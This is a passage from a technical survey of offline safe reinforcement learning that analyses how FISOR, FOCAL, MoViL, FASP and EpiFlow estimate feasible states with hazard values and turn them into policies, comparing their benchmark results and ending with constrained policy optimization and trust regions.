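FISOR fits $V_h$ with the loss from implicit Q-learning, reversed so that it favors low values instead of high ones. Actions with hazard values below $V_h$ get weight $\tau$ and those above it get $1-\tau$, so at FISOR's setting of $\tau = 0.9$ the safer actions count nine times as much. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the hazard value of the safest logged action. Training alternates between this fit and the discounted update, which uses $V_h(s')$ in place of the minimum over actions. FISOR also trains two $Q_h$ networks and uses the higher estimate, which guards against underestimating the hazard.

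At $\tau = 0.9$ the estimate can lie far above the safest action. Suppose half of the logged actions in a state are safe, with hazard value −1, and the other half cause a violation one step later, with hazard value 24.7. The state is feasible, since the controller can choose a safe action. But the reversed expectile is the value $V$ at which the weighted pulls from both sides balance:

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (24.7 - V) = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times (V + 1)$$

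This gives $V \approx 1.6$, so the learner classifies the state as infeasible, as it does whenever more than about 27% of the logged actions lead to an immediate violation. The threshold would be about 90% with $M = 1$, and about 80% with $M = 25$ and $\tau = 0.99$. The large $M$ that protects against distant violations therefore makes FISOR overcautious in states where the log contains many unsafe actions.

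In a small navigation task with two hazards, Zheng and colleagues found that a lower $\tau$ led to a smaller estimated feasible region. They consider this acceptable because a region that is too small is unlikely to include unsafe states. However, underestimating the region can also cause safe actions to be left out of policy training. In the example, the state has a positive hazard value while its safe actions have negative ones. This combination is impossible for exact values, so Keswani and colleagues treat it as a sign of estimation error and exclude such transitions, which here are the safe actions, when they train FOCAL's policy.

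### Does the hazard value work better than a cost value?

An expected cost of exactly zero also means that no violation will follow, so a learner could in principle identify feasible states with an ordinary cost value. Zheng and colleagues tested this in the navigation task, using 50,000 transitions from a trained controller and 50,000 from a random one. They found the true feasible region by simulating the safest manoeuvre from each state, which was to brake and turn away from the hazards as hard as possible. The region where the learned hazard value was zero or below matched the true region well. Counting states as feasible when their estimated cost value was at most 0.001 wrongly excluded a large part of the true region.

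They then replaced the hazard value with a cost value in FISOR and trained it on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks:

| Task | Return, hazard value | Return, cost value | Cost, hazard value | Cost, cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CarRun | 0.73 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 5.12 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
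| BallCircle | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.16 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The hazard value gave a higher return than the cost value on every task, with an average of 0.39 compared with −0.03. The version with the cost value also exceeded the cost limit on DroneRun and CarCircle. FISOR pursues reward only in states it estimates to be feasible, so a learner that wrongly excludes most states has little chance to learn the task. This explains the low returns, but not why the cost on DroneRun rose to more than five times the limit.

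The margin for error may matter more here than the use of a worst violation. When $h$ takes only two values, a single unavoidable violation $k$ steps ahead gives a cost value of $0.99^k$ and a hazard value of $-1 + 26 \times 0.99^k$. Both values rank states by danger in the same order, but the hazard estimate for a safe state can be wrong by almost 1 before the state is misclassified as unsafe, while a cost estimate with a threshold of 0.001 can be wrong by only 0.001. Few networks are that accurate on a quantity that reaches 100 when every step is a violation, so a looser cost threshold might have closed part of the gap.

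### Errors that come from the log

A learner that considers only logged actions will miss any way of staying safe that requires an action not in the log. If no driver in the log braked harder than 3 m/s², the car at 8 m/s appears to need 10.7 m to stop, and the learner will class its state as infeasible even though full braking would stop it in time. This error makes the policy cautious. A network can also make the opposite error, classing an infeasible state as feasible, when it generalises to actions or states that are not in the log, because nothing in the data corrects an estimate that is too low.

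Rare violations make such errors more likely. Suppose only one driver in the log took a particular bend at high speed, and got through by luck. The data then show a fast approach with no violation, and the network can assign it a hazard value near −1. The reversed expectile then gives this action nine times the weight of an action that looks dangerous. More data from ordinary driving would not help, since the learner needs examples close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. Keswani and colleagues write that poor coverage near this boundary can lead to both violations and excessive caution. They also found that FOCAL's hazard estimates classed some unsafe actions as feasible when the policy selected actions, and they conclude that the method gives no guarantee for individual states.

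Random dynamics change what the hazard value means. The discounted update fits $Q_h$ by squared error, so it averages over chance outcomes instead of taking the worst one. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the first violation, with $\gamma^T = 0$ if there never is one. With FISOR's two values of $h$, the formula for a certain violation becomes

$$V_h = -1 + 26\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right]$$

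under the policy that makes this expectation smallest. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is the probability of a violation, with later violations counting for less. A state is then feasible if this discounted probability is at most $1/26$, or about 3.8%.

Under the learned value, a state can therefore count as feasible even if the brakes fail once in 10,000 attempts, which the strict definition of feasibility would not allow. But this turns a hard constraint into a limit on the probability of a violation. $M$ sets that limit, which would be 50% with $M = 1$. The discount also makes the limit looser than 3.8% suggests. If every step carries a 1 in 3,000 chance of a violation whatever the controller does, the discounted probability is 3.2% and the state counts as feasible, even though the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 28%.

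### Replacing the discounted value

One way to repair the discounting error is to apply the discount so that it never changes the sign of the value. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues do this in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026). They prove that their update is a contraction and that its zero level still marks the exact boundary of the original problem.

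A discount can preserve the sign. If the value is the largest $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ along the trajectory, then a violation of 25 that is $k$ steps away contributes $25\gamma^k$, which is always positive. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, this is only about 0.001, and a modest fitting error could reverse the sign. El-Hajj and colleagues found close agreement in numerical tests, but they have not proved that the version with fitted values converges, and their implementation needs to know the system's dynamics. *Contract2Reach* (2026) removes the discount and obtains a contraction from how it discretizes the differential equation. Its solution converges to the original value, but the differential equation contains the dynamics, which an offline learner does not have.

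Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for logged data, MoViL, that estimates a series of sets instead of a discounted value. The first set, $\mathcal{K}_0$, contains every state without a violation. Each later set keeps the states from which some action is certain to lead into the previous set:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{K}_k \text{ with probability } 1\}$$

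A state in $\mathcal{K}_k$ is one from which a controller can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The car that will hit the wall in 14 steps belongs to $\mathcal{K}_{13}$ but not to $\mathcal{K}_{14}$. The sets can only shrink as $k$ grows. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild continuity conditions, they converge to the true feasible region, which they call the *viability kernel*.

In practice, MoViL trains one classifier per set. A logged transition is a positive example if it caused no violation and its next state belonged to the previous set. These labels are 0 or 1, so they do not shrink with distance as discounted values do. Training weights positive examples much more heavily than negative ones. Calibration on separate data then corrects for this weighting, giving the probability that a logged action from a state continued safely. MoViL keeps states where this probability is at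 least 10%. In the earlier example with immediate violations, FISOR's settings required about 73% of the logged actions to be safe.

A wrongly excluded state can never return to the set under this rule, and losing it can cause the rule to exclude the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore add *witness protection*, which keeps a recorded state in the $k$-th set, whatever the classifier predicts, if at least $k$ violation-free steps follow it in the log.

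The feasibility estimates from MoViL, FISOR and the method of El-Hajj and colleagues were compared with a grid solution for a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer to avoid a round obstacle. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 transitions, while the method of El-Hajj and colleagues used the known dynamics.

| Method | Infeasible states classed as feasible | Feasible states classed as infeasible | Training time |
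|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL has the highest overall accuracy, but FISOR is the only method that made no dangerous errors in this test. Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to a mismatch between its zero threshold and the true boundary. The reversed expectile is a more likely cause, because the log contained random and extreme steering, so many of the actions near the obstacle were bad. Discounting alone cannot explain the caution, because it can only make the feasible region too large.

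The test also provides little information about distant violations. MoViL's estimate was already close to its final accuracy after about ten sets, so almost every infeasible state was within about ten steps of a collision. At that distance, a discount of 0.99 hardly matters. On the benchmark tasks, MoViL stops after at most 100 sets, so it cannot detect an unavoidable violation more than 100 steps away. FISOR's formula, with exact fitting, can detect one up to 324 steps away. MoViL may stop earlier, because training ends once the share of held-out states in the set has almost stopped changing. With the settings from the car test, training would stop even if a slow hazard were still removing one state in 2,000 from each set.

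Random dynamics also cause problems here. The 10% threshold does not distinguish a state where a tenth of the actions are reliably safe from one where every action is safe a tenth of the time. Witness protection has a similar flaw, since it counts a reckless driver's lucky run as proof of safety. Wang and Zhang's theorem about recovering the feasible region from a log assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. It also requires a bound on the classifier's error at every state still in the set, which a finite test cannot establish.

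When MoViL runs, it first proposes an action by imitating the highest-return fifth of the logged trajectories that met the cost limit. A separate pair of networks estimates how likely the action is to lead safely into the set, and MoViL carries it out if the lower estimate is at least 99%. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten similar candidates, without requiring that action to meet the 99% threshold.

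MoViL stayed within the cost limit of 10 on all 17 DSRL tasks. Its average normalised cost was 0.04 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.03 on MetaDrive, and its average return was 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR. The safety check accounts for much of the low cost. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, imitation without the check had a higher return than MoViL, but its average cost was close to the limit. A version that always took the action with the lowest predicted cost had a higher cost than MoViL and a much lower return. Removing the calibration step raised the cost, and removing witness protection raised it further and reduced the return.

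### Warnings from logged segments

A learner can also skip the recursion and check what happened next in the log. The FASP method, from *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), does this. It is meant to keep the learner from judging an action only by its immediate cost and from trusting value estimates for actions that the log does not cover.

For the first error, they give each logged action a *feasi-score*, which is the largest discounted cost in the next $H$ steps of its trajectory:

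$$\mathcal{F}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{0 \le t < H} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

They use a discount factor of 0.95 for this score and class an action as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.5. With a cost of 1 per violation, this marks every action taken 13 or fewer steps before a violation as unsafe.

Tao and colleagues present the score as a form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it leaves out the minimum over policies, so it measures what the logged controller did next rather than what the best controller could have done. If a driver approached a wall at a manageable speed and then failed to brake, the approach gets a bad score even though the car could have stopped. Conversely, a car that lost its last chance to stop 20 steps before a crash gets a good score at that moment. Tao and colleagues assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps once it is unavoidable, so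 the label is reliable only if the look-ahead is at least that long.

For the second error, FASP generates extra training examples with a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a model that encodes data compactly and can decode new samples from the code. The first group is state–action pairs that a classifier, trained on the feasi-score labels, labels unsafe. To obtain a second group unlike the logged data, Tao and colleagues use the model to generate pairs for scores and cost budgets slightly outside the range of the data, and keep those that it reconstructs poorly. They then train the cost network to give both groups a high average cost and the reward network to give them a low average reward. This discourages the policy from choosing dangerous or unfamiliar actions, but it depends on the generated examples resembling the mistakes the policy would make.

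An experiment with different thresholds shows how much the look-ahead matters. The first two columns give the thresholds and the look-ahead distances that Tao and colleagues list for them:

| Threshold | Look-ahead (steps) | Return, CarCircle | Return, PointGoal2 | Return, AntVelocity | Cost, CarCircle | Cost, PointGoal2 | Cost, AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 2.40 | 4.50 | 2.66 |
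| 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With a look-ahead of one step, the policy exceeded the cost limit on all three tasks. At 14 steps it met the limit on all of them. Beyond that, the cost fell only slightly while the return dropped sharply, to zero on AntVelocity. This would be expected from a score without a minimum over policies, because a longer look-ahead marks more harmless actions as unsafe when a driver later makes a mistake. The best look-ahead also differed between tasks. On CarCircle, the policy already met the limit at six steps, with a return of 1.00.

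FASP met the cost limit on all nine tasks, with an average return of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. FISOR had an average return of 0.48 and an average cost of 0.25 on the same tasks. Almost all of FISOR's cost came from AntRun, where Tao and colleagues measured a cost of 2.31 and Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.03.

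## How does a policy treat feasible and infeasible states differently?

FISOR, a method by Zheng and colleagues, gives the policy a different goal depending on whether it estimates that a state is feasible. In a feasible state, the goal is to maximize reward using only actions that keep the state feasible. In an infeasible state, a violation will follow whatever the policy does, so the goal is to make the violation as small as possible, regardless of reward.

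### One formula with two branches

The two goals are:

$$\text{If } V_h(s) \le 0:\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{using only actions with } Q_h(s,a) \le 0$$

$$\text{If } V_h(s) > 0:\quad \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_h(s,a)\right]$$

Here $A_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$ measures how much more dangerous an action is than the safest option the learner has estimated for that state. In both cases the policy must also stay within a KL bound of the behaviour policy. The Lagrange-multiplier derivation behind advantage-weighted regression then gives a solution of the same form, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, w(s,a)$, with the weight

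$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0 \\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0 \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$ are inverse temperatures. FISOR caps the weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones.

The car is 10 m from a wall and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Suppose the log contains three equally common actions for the next half second: full braking, half braking and coasting. Each action's hazard value is minus the distance that would be left to the wall if the car braked fully after that action. The reward advantages are made up and favour speed.

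| Speed | Action | Reward advantage | Hazard value | Weight | Share of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (feasible) | Full braking | −0.3 | −2.00 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 8 m/s (feasible) | Half braking | 0.1 | −0.13 | 1.35 | 77% |
| 8 m/s (feasible) | Coasting | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 m/s (infeasible) | Full braking | not used | 2.50 | 1 | over 99.99% |
| 10 m/s (infeasible) | Half braking | not used | 4.88 | 0.000007 | under 0.01% |
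| 10 m/s (infeasible) | Coasting | not used | 7.50 | about $10^{-11}$ | under 0.01% |

Without the hazard condition, coasting would have the largest weight at 8 m/s, and the new policy would choose it 72% of the time. At 10 m/s, the car will crash whichever action the policy takes, but full braking reduces its impact speed from 10 m/s to about 4.5 m/s.

On the benchmark tasks, the infeasible branch can't reduce the severity of a violation in this way, because $h$ is 25 for every violation. The hazard value in an infeasible state therefore depends only on how soon the violation comes. If one action leads to a light scrape on the next step and another to a serious crash 20 steps later, their hazard values are 24.7 and 20.3, and the action that leads to the crash gets a weight more than a billion times larger. Once a violation has begun, $h(s) = 25$ and the update returns 25 for every action,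 so all the weights are equal and FISOR imitates the log.

### Training the values before the policy

The original problem uses the values of the policy that the learner is training, so the learner would have to train the policy and its values together. Zheng and colleagues instead use the values of the best possible policies, which stay the same while the learner's policy changes.

For reward, they rely on a known identity. The expected return $J(\pi)$ of any policy equals the return of the best policy plus the advantages, measured against that best policy, of the actions it takes along the way:

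$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_r^*) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_r^*(s,a)\right]$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits each state. A policy that picks the action with the highest advantage in every state therefore earns the highest return. For safety, an action with $Q_h^* \le 0$ leads to another feasible state, where such an action is again available, so a policy that always chooses one never violates the constraint. FISOR can thus train its hazard values first, then its reward values with implicit Q-learning, and finally its policy.

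Zheng and colleagues also tried the joint approach. They started with the reachability method of Yu and colleagues, which trains a policy, its values and a Lagrange multiplier together, and added a term that keeps the policy close to the logged data. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this combined method had an average normalised return of −0.08 and an average normalised cost of 17.13, compared with 0.39 and 0.10 for FISOR. The two methods also use different types of policy, so separate training may not explain the whole difference.

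The reward part of the argument has a gap. Choosing the action with the highest advantage in every state gives the highest return only if the policy can always take the best action, and the hazard condition rules some of those actions out. Suppose a robot reaches a fork. The right route is safe and earns 7. The left route earns 10 if the robot cuts through a forbidden zone and 2 if it turns back at the edge. Both turns are feasible, because the robot can still turn back after going left. FISOR learns its reward values from the whole log, including runs that broke the rules, so it values the left turn at 10 and gives it about 8,000 times the weight of the right turn. The hazard condition then makes the robot turn back at the edge of the zone, so it earns 2 instead of the 7 it could have earned safely.

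### Turning the weights into actions

FISOR represents its policy with a *diffusion model*, a generative model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. To train an ordinary diffusion model on the log, a learner mixes random noise $z$ into a logged action $a$ to produce a noisy action $a_t$, and trains a network $z_\theta$ to predict the noise. FISOR multiplies each example's error by its weight:

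$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\, z,\, t}\left[\, w(s,a)\, \left\| z - z_\theta(a_t, s, t) \right\|^2 \,\right]$$

An action with a weight of 1.35 counts as if it appeared 1.35 times in the log, and an action with a weight of zero is ignored. The network therefore learns to generate actions as if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ had produced the log. Zheng and colleagues prove that the network matches $\pi^*$ exactly with unlimited data and network capacity. Many earlier methods instead trained a second network to guide the noise removal at every noise level, which is harder and adds its own errors.

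When FISOR runs, it samples 16 candidate actions from the diffusion model and carries out the one with the lowest hazard value. It does so even in feasible states, which can undo much of the effect of the reward weights. In the example at 8 m/s, the trained policy is most likely to sample half braking, and only 23% of its samples are full braking. But there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of 16 samples is full braking, so the car nearly always brakes fully. In tests on CarPush1, a task in which a simulated car pushes an object past hazards, Zheng and colleagues found that the policy became more conservative as the number of candidates increased, with little effect on whether it met the cost limit.

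In FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues instead discard the candidates with a positive hazard value and choose the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. The car would then nearly always use half braking, which leaves only 13 cm to spare.

### What happens without each part

Zheng and colleagues removed two parts of FISOR, one at a time, and measured the normalised cost on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In one version, they set the weight to zero in all infeasible states. In the other, they replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy, which represents the actions in each state as a single bell curve.

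| Task | FISOR | No infeasible objective | No diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

FISOR met the cost limit on all six tasks, while each reduced version met it on only one. On CarGoal2, the average cost per episode rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit of 10, or from about 3 to about 55.

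These results show that a policy needs training in infeasible states, but not that it needs FISOR's particular objective there. With a weight of zero, the policy learns nothing from infeasible states and has to extrapolate from feasible ones. A fairer comparison would give every action in infeasible states a weight of 1, so that the policy imitates the logged actions there. The difference between that version and FISOR would measure how much the hazard weights help.

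The diffusion result is consistent with the problem of passing an obstacle on the left or the right, where a single bell curve can make the middle action the most likely. The hazard condition can create the same problem by ruling out the middle of a range of actions and leaving safe ones on both sides.

### What the safety argument requires

The formula guarantees safety only if the hazard values are exact. If the learner wrongly estimates the hazard value of coasting at 8 m/s as −0.1 instead of 2, coasting passes the hazard condition, and its high reward makes it the most likely action, with a probability of 72%. Unsafe shortcuts often earn more reward, so the reward weights tend to magnify this kind of mistake.

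Choosing among 16 candidates corrects some of these errors. Here full braking still has the lowest estimate, at −2, so the car brakes. But if the estimate for coasting were −3, the same rule would select coasting almost every time. Choosing the lowest of many estimates tends to select one that is too low. If 16 equally dangerous actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will on average be about 1.8 below the true value. FISOR uses the higher of two hazard estimates to reduce this bias, but both networks learn from the same log and may make the same mistakes.

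The log must also contain a safe action for the state. In continuous tasks, an exact state rarely appears twice, so the log usually contains only one action for it. If the state is feasible but that action is unsafe, the action's weight is zero and the state drops out of policy training. The policy's behaviour in that state then depends on what the network has learned from similar states.

Even when safe actions are present, they may be too rare for the KL bound. If the behaviour policy chose a safe action with probability $p$, any policy that uses only safe actions has a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. This minimum is 0.4 when two thirds of the logged actions are safe, but 3.0 when only 5% are. If the bound is lower than this minimum, no policy can satisfy both the KL bound and the safety requirement. FISOR avoids this conflict in practice because it fixes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ and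 never enforces a particular bound. Its policy can therefore move far from the log where safe behaviour was rare.

Finally, training enforces the hazard condition only in logged states. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds only if the ratio $d^\pi(s)/d^{\mathcal{D}}(s)$ stays below some finite constant, where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the policy visits and $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of states in the log. The policy must therefore never visit a state that the log could not contain. They describe this as a longstanding problem in offline reinforcement learning, and FISOR does not solve it.

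### Does FISOR give up too much reward?

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FISOR as safe under tight cost limits but poor at earning reward. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) criticize most reachability methods for handling only hard constraints, when many tasks allow a limited total cost. They extend reachability to these tasks and report that their method stays safe while matching or outperforming earlier ones on standard benchmarks and a real-world ship navigation task.

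Zheng and colleagues accept that a hard constraint makes a policy more conservative. They argue that a single unsafe outcome can have severe consequences in settings such as industrial control and autonomous driving, so an algorithm should pursue reward only after it has met the safety requirement. By that standard, high returns from policies that exceed the cost limit don't count against FISOR.

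This is a good defence of hard constraints, but it doesn't show that FISOR loses reward because it has one. In the FISOR paper's own tests, two methods with soft constraints each had a higher return and a lower cost than FISOR on one task. On CarRun, COptiDICE had a return of 0.92 and no cost, while FISOR had a return of 0.73 and a cost of 0.14. On DroneRun, the Constrained Decision Transformer had nearly twice FISOR's return and about half its cost.

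FOCAL is a closer comparison because it estimates hazard values with the same update and the same two values of $h$ as FISOR. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, Keswani and colleagues report an average return of 0.54 for FOCAL and 0.39 for FISOR, with costs of 0.17 and 0.10. On BallCircle, FOCAL's return was 0.55 and FISOR's was 0.34, both with zero cost. FOCAL trains its policy differently and chooses the most rewarding feasible candidate, so much of FISOR's lost reward on these tasks seems to come from how it turns hazard values into actions. The MetaDrive results don't support this explanation, because there the two methods had almost the same return and FOCAL's cost was nearly three times as high.

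FISOR also loses reward when it misclassifies a feasible state as infeasible. This can happen when half of the logged actions are safe and the other half lead to an immediate violation. The infeasible branch then gives all the safe actions the maximum weight of 150 and the unsafe ones almost none. The policy still behaves safely, but it doesn't favor the safe actions with higher reward.

### EpiFlow: how much reward is compatible with safety?

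*EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) argues that methods such as FISOR lose performance because they learn reward and safety separately and switch between them. EpiFlow instead estimates the highest return a policy can earn from each state without ever violating the constraint. At the fork, this return is 7, so a learner with accurate estimates would turn right.

EpiFlow treats the return as a target $z$ and asks whether any policy can reach it safely. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is zero or above in safe states and negative in a violation. The value of a state and target is

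$$\hat{V}(s,z) = \max_{\pi} \min\left\{ \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t - z,\;\; \min_t \gamma^t \ell(s_t) \right\}$$

The first term is how far the return exceeds the target, and the second is the worst discounted safety margin. $\hat{V}$ is zero or above only if a single policy meets the target and stays safe. At the fork, a target of 7 passes because the right-hand route reaches it safely, but a target of 8 fails because that route falls short by 1 and the shortcut breaks the safety condition. The highest target that passes, $z^*(s)$, is the best safe return. An epigraph is the region above a function's graph. Tayal and colleagues call this method an epigraph formulation because it finds the best return as the edge of a region of states and targets.

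The value obeys a recursion:

$$\hat{V}(s,z) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \gamma \max_a \hat{V}(s',z')\right\}, \qquad z' = \frac{z-r}{\gamma}$$

The target changes as the policy collects reward. With a target of 7, a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target at the next state is 6.67. EpiFlow replaces the maximum over actions with an expectile over logged actions, as implicit Q-learning does.

Tayal and colleagues found that a network trained only on this recursion mostly ignores the target. They attribute this to limited data, but more data would not remove the problem. Let $V_\ell(s)$ be the best achievable safety margin when reward doesn't matter. This function satisfies the recursion exactly for every target, so the recursion alone can't distinguish it from the correct answer. EpiFlow therefore adds a penalty whenever the estimate breaks the upper bound

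$$\hat{V}(s,z) \le \min\left\{V_r(s) - z,\; V_\ell(s)\right\}$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the best return without the safety condition. At the fork, the bound alone would allow a target of 10. Once the robot has turned back, however, the bound rules out any target above 2, and the recursion carries this information back to the fork.

Another weakness is that the discount shrinks distant safety margins toward zero, so every feasible state has an exact safety value of zero, which is also the threshold for passing. In FISOR, a safe state has a value of −1, which leaves some room for error. In EpiFlow, small estimation errors can make a target look achievable when it isn't, or the reverse. Tayal and colleagues report that their search for the highest target was stable in practice, but attribute the remaining violations on three tasks to targets that were slightly too high near the boundary, where data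 were sparse.

EpiFlow's policy uses *flow matching*, a generative method that learns to move random noise along a path to a realistic action. This model imitates the logged actions, and a simpler network learns to produce similar actions in a single step while maximising the estimated value at the target $z^*(s)$. This value covers both reward and safety. If no target passes, the policy uses the lowest target and tries to recover safety.

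### Do EpiFlow's results answer the complaint?

In experiments by Tayal and colleagues, EpiFlow usually had a higher return and a lower cost than FISOR. However, FISOR often scored much lower in their re-run than Zheng and colleagues had reported. The table compares the results on ten of the fourteen tasks that appear in both papers: six from Safety-Gymnasium and the four Run tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. It gives the normalised return, with the normalised cost in brackets.

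| Task | FISOR, original result | FISOR, re-run | EpiFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.49 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 (0.28) | 0.10 (0.24) | 0.22 (0.06) |
| CarButton1 | −0.02 (0.26) | −0.27 (0.44) | −0.14 (0.07) |
| AntVelocity | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.00) |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.77 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) |
| SwimmerVelocity | −0.04 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.10) | −0.04 (0.00) |
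| AntRun | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.16 (0.00) | 0.33 (0.00) |
| BallRun | 0.18 (0.00) | 0.22 (0.00) | 0.33 (0.00) |
| CarRun | 0.73 (0.14) | 0.72 (0.00) | 0.95 (0.00) |
| DroneRun | 0.30 (0.55) | 0.18 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.00) |

EpiFlow's average return over these ten tasks is 0.38, well above the 0.25 for the re-run of FISOR and slightly below the 0.42 for the original. Its cost is at least as low as the original FISOR's on all ten, but on CarGoal1 it earns almost no reward, which is the fault critics find in FISOR. The two papers tested their policies differently. Tayal and colleagues used 500 starting states that they had selected as safe and a cost limit of 10 throughout, while Zheng and colleagues used 20 episodes per training run and a limit of 5 on the four Run tasks. The change of limit affects only the normalised costs, so it can't explain the gap in returns.

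The better evidence for the epigraph formulation is an experiment in which Tayal and colleagues combined FISOR's hazard values with EpiFlow's flow-matching policy. Across nine tasks, including their own boat simulation, the average return was 0.23 for FISOR, 0.26 for the combination and 0.32 for EpiFlow, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the new value and the rest from the new policy. The average cost fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.03. These results support the claim that learning reward and safety together recovers some of the lost return, although the problem that lowered FISOR's scores in the re-run may have affected the combination as well.

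EpiFlow still depends on accurate values and a suitable type of policy. In the boat simulation, it had no violations with either flow matching or a diffusion model, but averaged 18.6 per episode when Tayal and colleagues used weighted imitation. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. With random dynamics, it would have to account for the worst state that could follow each action, but a log records only the state that actually followed.

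## What does a trust region guarantee when no new data can be collected?

A learner can also try to stay safe by changing its policy only a little at a time. If the current policy meets the cost limit, a policy that acts almost the same way should have almost the same cost. A *trust region* requires an updated policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence $\delta$ of a reference policy. Researchers first combined trust regions with cost limits for online learning, where a program can run each new policy and measure its cost. Offline methods such as FAWAC use the same mathematics but can't run a new policy to measure its cost.

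### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, an online algorithm that tries to keep the policy within its cost limit throughout training. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted cost, averaged over starting states. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO finds the next one by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

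$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le \kappa, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

where $d^{\pi_k}$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi_k$ visits each state, and $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over those states.

The left side of the cost condition predicts the new policy's cost by taking the current cost and adding the change that the new actions should cause. The prediction would be exact if the average ran over the states that the new policy visits. But CPO has data only from $\pi_k$, and even a small change in actions can take a robot to different states. For example, a car that turns into a side street slightly more often will also meet that street's hazards more often.

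The trust region limits this error. Achiam and colleagues prove that the prediction is wrong by at most $2\gamma\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance between the policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Together these results give

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

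The quantity $\epsilon_c$ measures the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action can cause at a single step, in any state. The square in the denominator makes the bound loose. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the changes over the whole future, and the other accounts for the effect of each changed action on all later states.

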